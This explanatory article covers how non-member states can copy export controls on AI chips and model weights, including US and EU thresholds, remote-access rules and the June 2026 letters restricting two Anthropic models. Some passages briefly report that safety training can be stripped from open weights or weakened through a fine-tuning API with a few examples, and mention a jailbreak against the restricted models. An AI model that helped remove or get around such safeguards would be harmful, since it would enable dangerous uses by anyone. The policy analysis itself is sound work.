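# How non-members adopt export control standards for AI chips and model weights

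## What is an export control regime, and what can a non-member adopt?

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They cover weapons as well as dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Advanced AI chips, which companies use to train and run large AI models, are dual-use. Governments have also considered controls on model weights, the learned numbers that someone needs, along with the model's code, to run a model.

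One country's refusal to sell achieves little if the buyer can order the same item from another country. Supplier states have therefore formed export control regimes, groups that agree by consensus on common lists and guidelines, which each member then applies through its own law. Many non-members copy the lists. Non-members are important to the control of AI chips because companies trade, make or install the chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), none of which belongs to the regime that covers computers.

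### The four regimes

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, lists four regimes in its yearbook. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear material and equipment. Its first participants joined in 1974, and its *Participants* page lists 48 governments. The Australia Group, founded in 1985, covers the ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. Australia Group (2025) counted 42 countries and the European Union at its anniversary meeting. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), founded in 1987, covers missiles and drones and has 35 members, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, covers conventional arms and the wide range of dual-use goods that could improve them. Some counts add a fifth regime, the Zangger Committee, which also deals with nuclear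 goods.

None of the four regimes is based on a treaty. The NSG therefore calls its members "participating governments", though "member" is the usual shorthand for participants in all four.

### How Wassenaar works

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the export control regime most relevant to computing. It replaced COCOM, the committee through which 17 states coordinated their controls on trade with the Eastern bloc during the Cold War. COCOM closed in March 1994, and Wassenaar admitted several former Eastern bloc countries, including Russia. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page lists 42 participating states. They maintain a munitions list with 22 main entries and a dual-use list with nine categories, including electronics (Category 3) and computers (Category 4). The dual-use list has more than 1,000 items, and the members revise it every year.

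All decisions require consensus, so any one of the 42 members can block a new entry. In its Wassenaar chapter, prepared by the Arrangement's secretariat, the WTO handbook *International export regulations and controls* describes these decisions as "politically binding", with implementation left to national discretion. Members have also differed on what the dual-use list is. Russia and Ukraine regarded it as a reference list to help in the selection of goods, according to a footnote in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015).

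Each member has great power over the wording of the list but almost no power over what other members export, and it cannot veto their sales. Suppose Germany refuses a licence for a machine on the Sensitive List, a stricter annex to the dual-use list, because it distrusts a buyer outside the Arrangement. Germany reports the refusal to the other members within 60 days, but Japan may still approve the same sale. If Japan does so within three years of the refusal, it must tell the other members within 60 days but has no further duty. For ordinary dual-use items, members report refusals only in bulk, twice a year.

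These reports concern sales to non-members and stay confidential among the members. Members may also exchange information about acquisition networks, sensitive end users and diversion (the movement of an item to someone no government authorised to have it) in non-member countries. A non-member that has copied the whole list can therefore still be the subject of warnings it never sees.

### Copying comes before membership

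Wassenaar is open in principle to any state, but admission too requires consensus. The founding document, the Initial Elements, gives the factors that members weigh:

- whether the state produces or exports arms or industrial equipment;
- whether it already uses the Wassenaar lists as a reference in its own controls;
- its non-proliferation policies, including adherence to the lists and guidelines of the other regimes and to the main weapons treaties;
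- whether its export controls are fully effective.

The members added the factor about the lists in December 2003, so a country is expected to copy the lists before it joins. The guidelines for applicant countries also encourage a candidate to describe how it brings the lists into domestic law and regularly updates them, so a candidate that copied them only once would have a weak application.

The other regimes expect much the same. The Australia Group requires national controls on every item on its lists, backed by licensing, enforcement and penalties. According to the MTCR's *Membership* page, its partners consider whether a candidate has a legally based system that applies the regime's guidelines.

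A state that has done all this may still wait a long time. India became Wassenaar's 42nd participant after a decision in December 2017. Eight years later the number was still 42, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reported only that members had "reviewed the progress of current membership applications". Wassenaar has no observer status, but members offer outreach, which in 2025 included a technical briefing for non-participating states on recent changes to the lists.

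### Who is outside which regime

Whether a place is a "non-member" depends on the regime. The table shows where eleven places stand in each regime, chosen because they matter for the trade in AI chips or for the history of copied controls. It includes the year a government joined where the regimes' records or press reports give one.

| | Wassenaar Arrangement | Nuclear Suppliers Group | MTCR | Australia Group |
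|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No | No | No | No |
| Malaysia | No | No | No | No |
| Taiwan | No | No | No | No |
| Israel | No | No | No (informal adherent) | No |
| UAE | No | No | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | No | No |
| Thailand | No | No | No | No |
| Indonesia | No | No | No | No |
| Brazil | No | Yes (1996) | Yes | No |
| China | No | Yes (2004) | No | No |
| India | Yes (2017) | No | Yes (2016) | Yes (2018) |

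Eight of the eleven belong to no regime. China belongs only to the NSG. India belongs to the other three regimes but not the NSG, mainly because it has not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil helps write the nuclear and missile lists but has no vote on the Wassenaar list, which covers computers. Wassenaar membership matters most for AI chips, and India is the only one of the eleven that has it.

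A country's status can differ from one regime to another. Kazakhstan, which is not in the table, is a full participant in the NSG, has declared that it will follow the rules of the MTCR and the Australia Group without belonging to either, and is outside Wassenaar.

Membership also has effects in American law. The Export Administration Regulations, the US rules for dual-use trade, sort destinations into Country Groups, which help determine whether an exporter needs a licence and whether a licence exception is available. A licence exception lets an exporter who meets stated conditions ship a listed item without an individual licence. Destinations in the A groups get more favourable treatment than those in the D groups. Some columns track regime membership. Column A:4 identifies NSG members, so it leaves out a state that copies the NSG's lists without joining. When Kazakhstan joined the NSG,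 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added it to the column through *Addition of Kazakhstan to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), and Other Revisions* (2003).

Other placements depend on US relations with the country. Mondaq's *Bureau Of Industry And Security Issues Final Rule Removing Cambodia* (2026) reports that in February 2026, after the two governments reached a trade agreement, Cambodia left group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo. Cambodia remains in group D:1, and the restrictions on exports to its military still apply.

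### The parts of a control system

A control list has no effect until a state builds a system to apply it. Wassenaar's guidelines for applicants describe what such a system contains. The parts are easiest to follow through a single shipment, such as a rack of servers that a trader in a non-member state wants to sell to a customer abroad.

The trader first compares the servers with the control list, which gives technical descriptions of the items that need a licence. If the servers match an entry, the trader applies for a licence. Officials then consider the destination and the security situation around it, how sensitive the item is, who the buyer is and what the buyer says the servers are for. They may also demand a written assurance about the end use.

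If the servers fall just short of the technical description, the list does not cover them, but a catch-all control may. A catch-all control requires a licence for unlisted items when the exporter knows of a dangerous end use or end user, or has been told of one by the authorities. Wassenaar members have agreed only on a fairly narrow version. They adopted a statement on unlisted dual-use items in December 2003, and the Arms Control Association describes their commitment as covering goods for a military end use where the recipient is under an arms embargo. A state that wants a broader catch-all has to write it into its own law.

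Separate controls cover servers and other goods from abroad. Re-export controls apply when imported goods leave for a third country. Transit and transshipment controls apply to goods that only pass through, for example by moving between ships in a free port. The applicants' guidelines also mention brokering, in which a local middleman arranges a sale between two other countries and the goods never enter the middleman's own. These provisions may matter more to a trading hub than the ordinary export licence, because controlling only the goods it makes would miss most of the chips that companies move through it.

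The last part is enforcement, which requires an agency with the power to investigate, officers at the border, and penalties. The system also has to cover software and technology sent abroad electronically, where customs has no physical shipment to inspect. Export lawyers call this an intangible transfer, and any control on model weights would depend on covering it.

States outside Wassenaar can have most of these controls. Kazakhstan's State Revenue Committee's *Regarding compliance with the legislation of the Republic of Kazakhstan* describes a control list of "specific goods", licences for their export and import, and permits for their transit. The Ministry of Industry and Construction issues the licences, and the revenue authorities monitor the border, including with Kazakhstan's partners in the Eurasian Economic Union. The system resembles a member's on paper, but a transit permit requirement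 doesn't show how often officials inspect trucks.

### Three kinds of adoption

A non-member's simplest option is to copy a regime's control list into its own law. The regimes publish their lists, so a government needs nobody's consent to do this. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) describes that group's guidelines and lists as de facto international standards. Copying a list commits the state to nothing beyond its own statute. It can leave out entries it dislikes, and it can fall behind when the regime revises the list. It can also ignore the policy that goes with the list. The MTCR, for instance, pairs its list with guidelines on how to judge an application, and a state could adopt the list and then approve nearly every application.

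A larger step is to become an adherent, a non-member that formally promises to follow a regime's guidelines as well as its lists. In a plenary statement quoted in WorldECR's *Ringing the changes*, the MTCR's members invited states to notify the regime in writing that they had established controls and would keep to the list and guidelines, "including any subsequent changes". An adherent thus accepts future decisions on which it has no vote. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *How can a government adhere to the NSG Guidelines?*, a government adheres by sending a letter to the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency. For the Australia Group, a government only has to notify the chair, and members do not vote on whether to accept the notice.

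Few states have taken this step. The MTCR recognises Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as adherents. NTI adds a few less formal cases, including Israel, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation names Kazakhstan as the only adherent of the Australia Group. Wassenaar's Initial Elements contain no comparable procedure, and their term "prospective adherents" refers to candidates for membership. A non-member that wants to control AI chips therefore has no formal way to adhere to Wassenaar, but it can copy the control list or look for standards outside the regime.

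A non-member can also match controls set outside the regime. These may be plurilateral, meaning that several states adopt them in parallel without a regime's decision, or set by a single state, such as the American thresholds for AI chips. Such controls have become more common because the consensus rule lets any member block an addition to a regime's lists. SIPRI reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions to the Wassenaar lists, and that a growing number of states and the EU responded by adopting their own controls.

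The EU needed a legal route to do so, because its regulation allows changes to the common list, Annex I, only where they reflect international commitments that the member states have accepted. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the member states confirmed in May 2025 that they had accepted such commitments outside the consensus decisions. The European Commission then created a "500 series" of EU-only entries, including one for chips with very high computing performance. The member states accepted a second batch of commitments in April 2026, mainly on data-centre chips and chipmaking equipment, and the enlarged list took effect on 20 November 2026.

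Any government can also copy the EU's control list, Annex I. Norway, which belongs to Wassenaar but not the EU, uses Annex I as List II of its own export control regulation. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) predicted that Norway would add the new entries too, including those for chips. A government can copy either the Wassenaar dual-use list or Annex I and truthfully say it follows international standards, but only Annex I contains the EU's additional chip entries.

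## Which controls on AI chips can a non-member copy?

No regime has a control list entry specifically for AI chips. The Wassenaar dual-use list includes some specialised chips and rates computers by a measure that suits scientific supercomputers better than AI hardware. A non-member that wants to control AI chips must take its thresholds from the United States, which set them on its own in 2022 and 2023, or from the EU, which added similar ones in 2025 and 2026. The United States has since extended its controls to chips that customers rent over a network. Neither the Wassenaar list nor the EU list has an entry for such rentals.

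### How Wassenaar rates computers

Wassenaar's electronics category names specific types of chip, such as radiation-hardened circuits and programmable logic devices. Its computer category covers machines above a set level of adjusted peak performance (APP). To calculate a computer's APP, an exporter takes each processor's peak rate of additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. APP is measured in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second after weighting. The United States adopted the formula in April 2006 through the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

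Engineers need 64-bit numbers to simulate a nuclear explosion or the airflow over a wing. AI models work with much less precise arithmetic, and companies mostly train and run them using operations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. APP does not count those operations. Suppose chip A can perform 50 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 100 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Chip B can perform 1 trillion on 64-bit numbers, or 1,000 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If both count as vector processors, A has an APP of 45 and B has an APP of 0.9, although B is far better for training an AI model.

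The Wassenaar list may still cover some AI servers, because a machine with many chips can have high total 64-bit performance and because the list also controls some encryption equipment. The American list uses the ending ".z" for items that fall under an older entry and also contain advanced AI chips. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives examples including computers (4A003.z) and information-security equipment (5A002.z). But Wassenaar's coverage of AI servers is accidental, and a chip designer could cut most of the 64-bit circuits without making the chip worse for AI.

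Wassenaar members also raise the APP threshold as ordinary computers improve. They did so after their 2015 meeting, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*. The rule that brought this change into American law also contained changes that the members had not agreed on. A government that copies the American list therefore copies some American decisions as well as Wassenaar's.

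### The American thresholds

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced entries 3A090, for advanced chips, and 4A090, for computers and related equipment that contain them. According to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls*, these controls differed from most earlier ones because the United States adopted them alone, aimed them at China, and applied them to essentially commercial products. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor, had argued shortly before that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The Wassenaar Arrangement could hardly have adopted such a policy, since under its founding document it is not directed against any state.

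The American entries rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the operation**

A chip running a neural network mostly performs multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result is used.

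Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832, the figure given in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). At 16 bits the chip runs at half the speed, so its TPP is the same. In the earlier example, chip A has fifty times the APP of chip B but only a fifth of its TPP (3,200 compared with 16,000).

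A threshold on TPP alone would leave an easy way out, because a buyer could combine many smaller chips that each fall below it. BIS therefore added a second measure in October 2023, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area. According to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), the revised entry has two main levels:

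- 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.
- 3A090.b covers less powerful chips, namely those with a TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to below 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to below 5.92.

A chip with a TPP of 2,400 and 400 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 6 and falls under 3A090.a. Spreading the same TPP over 800 square millimetres lowers the density to 3, which puts the chip under 3A090.b. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), brought these thresholds into effect on 17 November 2023. BIS built its November 2026 controls on the same entries.

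Any government can write these thresholds into its own law, but the United States can change how it reviews licence applications without changing the control list. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to send certain chips to China and Macau from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The rule did not amend the control list. A government that had copied both the thresholds and the presumption of refusal would have become stricter than the United States when the rule took effect.

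### The deadlock in Wassenaar and the EU's alternative

The obvious way to give non-members a common standard for AI chips would be a new Wassenaar entry, which needs Russia's consent. Wassenaar members can evidently still agree on some revisions to the list, and the deadlock mainly affects emerging technologies. Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) claims that Russia has consistently vetoed additions since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which is too strong as a description of the whole list. The same article mentions changes that Wassenaar agreed in 2024, and The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* reports that the EU's 2026 update reflects Wassenaar decisions of 2025.

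Outsiders also know little about individual vetoes, because the members negotiate in confidence. Even the European Commission's white paper of January 2024 referred only to reports that Russia had blocked controls, as National Law Review notes. So it is hard to say whether an AI chip entry would pass if Russia alone changed its mind.

The EU's entries, which apply in all 27 member states, use the American metrics with somewhat different thresholds. The 2025 update covered chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. Since 20 November 2026 the list has also covered chips designed for data centres that have a TPP from 1,600 to below 6,000 and a density of at least 5.92. Computers and electronic assemblies that contain the listed chips need a licence too. The table applies both sets of thresholds to data-centre chips.

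| Data-centre chip | US entry 3A090 | EU list |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 6,000 or more | Covered | Covered |
| TPP from 1,600 to below 6,000, density of 5.92 or more | Covered | Covered since November 2026 |
| TPP from 4,800 to below 6,000, density below 5.92 | Covered | Not covered |
| TPP from 1,600 to below 4,800, density below 5.92 | Partly covered, under 3A090.b | Not covered |

An H100 is far above both thresholds, so the choice makes no difference for the most powerful chips. A state that copies the EU's numbers would leave out some weaker or less dense chips that the United States controls. In return, it would get an entry that does not single out China, because the EU requires a licence to export a listed item to any destination outside the EU.

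The Commission says member states accepted the extra commitments behind the EU's entries "within the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Brussels Times repeats this description, and Mondaq uses nearly the same words. The wording could mislead a government that wants to copy the entries, because the member states acted as Wassenaar participants but the Arrangement as a whole did not adopt the entries.

### Rented chips

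Controls on chip shipments do little to restrict customers who can use chips remotely. From November 2023, US rules required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country for an entity with its headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China or certain other places. So shipping them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore required a licence, as if the subsidiary were in China. But the subsidiary could still rent time on someone else's chips. BIS had long advised that "the service of providing computational capacity" fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

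Data centres then grew quickly in countries near China. According to the National Law Review article on the "toaster", Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, largely because of Chinese demand for rented computing power. However, import figures don't show who used the chips, and the article says some probably went on to China itself.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Under a presidential order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules used "AI". BIS said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third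 countries. The rule also requires licences for chip shipments to five named countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, but its data-centre control applies everywhere outside the United States.

Under the data-centre control, a seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips or servers if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" (the combined TPP of all the chips in question). These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. The group contains China, Russia, Iran and 19 others, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. No licence exception is available, and officials review applications case by case.

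### A worked example

Suppose a data centre outside the United States rents 700 H100s to a company with headquarters in Beijing. At 15,832 TPP each, the chips total 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold. The company then rents 100 more at a second site, and the operator runs the two sites as one system. Under the rule, linked data centres count together if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if their only connection is digital. The total is now 800 chips and 12.7 million TPP. The customer crossed the threshold at the 758th chip, so the operator needs a licence.

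If two unrelated Chinese companies rent 400 chips each, each has access to 6.3 million TPP, and together they have the same 12.7 million as before. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not clearly settle whether an operator must add separate customers together. A cautious operator would add them, and a government that copied the rule would do well to specify this in its own text.

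The threshold also allows fewer chips as each chip becomes more powerful. The National Law Review article lists Nvidia's newer B300 at 54,000 TPP, so 223 of them exceed the threshold, as do four of the large racks in which Nvidia sells them. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". It is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that each customer could have bought in a year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, a US rule of January 2025 that never came into use.

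Smaller data centres may face a second test. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" has always applied when a Chinese company is a data centre's main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the site's total computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) treats this "clarification" as an expansion. For example, a data centre with 500 H100s might rent 300 of them to one Chinese company. The company would have 4.7 million TPP, far below the first test's threshold of 12 million, but it would be using 60 percent of the site, so on BIS's reading the chips needed a licence. If a data centre with 100,000 H100s rented 1,000 to the same company, the company would be using only 1 percent of the site, but its 15.8 million TPP would exceed the first test's threshold.

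### Customer checks and the exemption for recommender systems

A chip seller cannot see who logs in to a data centre, so the rule makes the seller collect the data centre's own customer checks. The checks must show whether people or companies in China or the other listed places directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

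The checks extend to the customers' customers. BIS explains in the rule's preamble that the control applies if, for example, a data centre rents chips to a Japanese firm that trains an AI model for a Chinese company. Merely providing a model to the Chinese company is enough to trigger the control.

If the operator starts to give restricted companies more computing power than the threshold after delivery, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the hardware. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can therefore need a new licence without being moved. Sellers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this. Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith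 Freehills Kramer notes that applying by the deadline is not enough and that the rule does not expressly define "significant volume".

Commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products or content, are exempt, so a data centre may provide a restricted company with any amount of computing power if the company uses it only for that purpose. A Chinese retailer could rent 800 H100s to decide which shoes to show its customers, but not to run a chatbot that describes the shoes. According to Legal 500, a recommender also loses the exemption if it incorporates a model for generating text or images. Anyone who relies on the exemption must report the company's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks to BIS. The same chips can run recommenders and chatbots, so the exemption depends on the operator knowing what its customer runs.

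The control may not survive in this form. It is an interim rule, open to comments until mid-January 2027, and its legal basis is disputed. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access but has not become law. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier data-centre deals "contestable".

A foreign government that copied the control would not have this problem. BIS has to treat a change in how a chip is used abroad as a transfer of goods because its powers come from export law. The government of the country where the data centre is located can require the operator to have a licence for the service.

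### What a copy of the Wassenaar list leaves out

A hypothetical non-member has copied the whole Wassenaar dual-use list and enforces it well. Three companies in its territory each have 800 H100s. The first is a trader that sells its chips to a buyer in China. The second is a data centre that rents its chips to a Chinese company over the internet. The third is the local subsidiary of a Chinese group, which buys its chips from an importer for its own building.

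| Transaction | Wassenaar list | EU chip entries | US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export of the chips to China | No entry based on AI performance | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Rental to a Chinese company | Not covered | Not covered | Licence needed, unless only for a recommender system |
| Local sale to a Chinese group's subsidiary | Not covered | Not covered | Licence needed |

The trader's sale is the easiest to regulate, because the state can add the EU or US thresholds to its control list and use its existing licensing system. Until it does, it can stop the sale only under a catch-all control. The other two transactions involve no export from the state's territory, so adding goods to the list would not affect them.

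American law applies to all three companies even if a factory in Taiwan made the chips. BIS's foreign direct product rule for advanced computing extends US licence requirements to certain foreign-made items produced with US technology, and Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope. All three could therefore break American law without breaking any law of the country they operate in, and the local police and customs service would have no offence to investigate.

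To cover the rental and the local sale, the state would need new provisions on services and domestic sales, and it would have to decide whose companies they apply to. If it copied Country Group D:5, its statute would name China, perhaps its largest trading partner. It could instead require a licence for any foreign-owned customer buying or renting more than a set amount of computing power, but its officials would then have many more customers to check.

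## Which controls on model weights can a non-member copy?

The United States created a control list entry for model weights in January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it in November 2026. The Wassenaar list has never had such an entry. A non-member that wants to control weights can copy the old American text or write its own. The United States did enforce a control on AI models in June 2026, but it imposed that control on one company by private letter, so a non-member cannot copy it.

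### What leaves the country

Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). If each weight is one byte, the file is 2.8 terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send a copy abroad in about 37 minutes, and the sender would still have the original.

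Anyone who has a model's weights and code can run it on their own chips for as long as they like. They can also retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that this retraining takes only minutes and a few dozen examples.

Most customers of closed models never receive the weights. They send requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API) and get answers back, so the developer can refuse requests or cut a customer off. API access still carries risk, because some developers let customers retrain a model through the interface. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training through OpenAI's API with ten examples, for less than $0.20, though OpenAI could still have closed the account.

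Export law has traditionally treated sending a file of model weights abroad as an intangible transfer, and using the model to answer a foreign customer's requests as a service. BIS applied its old advice on rented computing power to cloud software too, as long as the provider transferred no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014.

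An American developer that wants to serve customers from a data centre in Malaysia must first copy its weights there. Copying the weights transfers the file, but customers' requests to the model do not. If an employee later sends the file to a buyer in a third country, the Malaysian authorities can treat that as an export offence only if Malaysian law covers weights.

### The American entry for weights

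BIS created entry 4E091 through the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The agency argued that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist in mass surveillance.

The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, and later fine-tuning counted towards the total. About 30,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed would need a little over three months to perform that many operations. BIS did not believe any existing model met the criteria in January 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, but it expected the most advanced models to do so soon.

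The same article lists three exclusions:

- weights that the developer has published;
- weights of a closed model that someone built from a published one, if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever is higher;
- weights of a closed model that took fewer operations to train than the largest published model.

The threshold could rise without a new rule because of the exclusion for smaller closed models. Suppose the largest model with published weights took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. A closed model that took 2 × 10^26 would be above the original threshold but exempt, because anyone could download a model trained with more operations. A government that copied this exclusion would need to know how many operations developers used to train their models, which they often keep secret.

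Exports of listed weights needed a licence for every destination. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) names 18 foreign destinations for which BIS presumed approval. BIS presumed refusal for all others. Regime membership did not decide which destinations were among the 18. They included Taiwan, which belongs to no regime, but not India, which belongs to Wassenaar.

A foreign direct product rule extended the entry to models trained abroad in data centres built around advanced chips subject to US controls. In an example from Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025), a Chinese company that trained a model in China on such chips would have needed a US licence to transfer the weights to another Chinese company in China.

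Other countries could copy the threshold and the exclusions almost word for word. The foreign reach would be harder to copy because it depended on American control over the chips. A non-member that neither designs nor makes advanced chips could require a license for weights leaving its territory, but it would have little control over a model trained and sold elsewhere.

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* attributes the decision to complaints from the technology industry and other countries. But the department only told its officials not to enforce the rule. 4E091 stayed in the published regulations, so a foreign official who copied them during the following year would have copied a control that the department did not intend to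 enforce. A year after the announcement, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress, National Law Review reports.

In its November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS removed 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule that applied to it. Holland & Knight lists no replacement for either among the rule's main changes. The new data-centre control requires a licence to supply chips, but not to supply models.

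### The June 2026 letters

While 4E091 was still in the regulations, the Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter instead to control two models. Such a letter privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent this one on 12 June 2026 to Anthropic, an American AI company that had just released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models. Anthropic could no longer give any foreign national access to the models without a licence, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

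The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon had raised the problem and the administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously. Anthropic disagreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), describing the known jailbreak as narrow and arguing that other public models could find the same software flaws.

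On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time.

He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to the German broadcaster DW. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions later that month, according to National Law Review, although exporting it no longer required a licence.

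The episode offers other governments very little to copy. One reason is that the department did not publish the letters. Another is that a list entry has to describe an item well enough for an exporter to recognise it, but the letter of 12 June named two products of one company. The public never learned which capability was the reason the products were controlled, how officials had measured it, or what would have been enough to release them. Four members of Congress asked for these criteria on 18 June, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), and also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026).

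A non-member would also have difficulty copying the legal grounds. Mayer Brown identifies two. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies. The other is a catch-all control for items that may reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Officials used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The letter also treated API access as an export, contrary to the earlier advisory opinions. An Anthropic customer sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

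Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS has often used private letters for chips and chipmaking equipment before introducing broader restrictions. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also move from letters to public rules for models by defining the technical features of concern and publishing them in 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list. Other countries would then have a published definition to copy.

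### Does a copied regime list already cover weights?

A non-member that has copied the Wassenaar list could try to control weights under the list's general terms, without a special entry. The list controls "technology", which it defines as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product, and the American definition is nearly the same. Weights are information, but it is hard to identify the product that they are necessary to develop, produce or use.

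Wassenaar's technology entries generally cover only "required" information, meaning information peculiarly responsible for the performance that puts a product on the list. If a company trained a small model on confidential engineering data to design a listed type of radiation-hardened chip, the model's weights might well count as technology for making that chip. The case is much weaker for a general-purpose model that knows something about chips among many other subjects. The June letter had a similar weakness. As Mayer Brown points out, it did not identify any controlled item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed to develop, produce or use.

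"Software" doesn't fit weights well either. Wassenaar defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions, whereas weights are numbers that a program reads. Weights arguably belong to the program, since they determine most of what the model does, but even software is controlled only if an entry covers it. BIS avoided the argument by giving weights their own entry, 4E091. The E marks it as a technology entry, and software entries have a D.

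Even a well-drafted entry would normally leave out open models. Wassenaar exempts technology and software "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further dissemination. The American entry had its own exclusion for published weights, and whether a model qualified could depend on its licence, according to Mondaq. A model that people may download but not pass on might not qualify.

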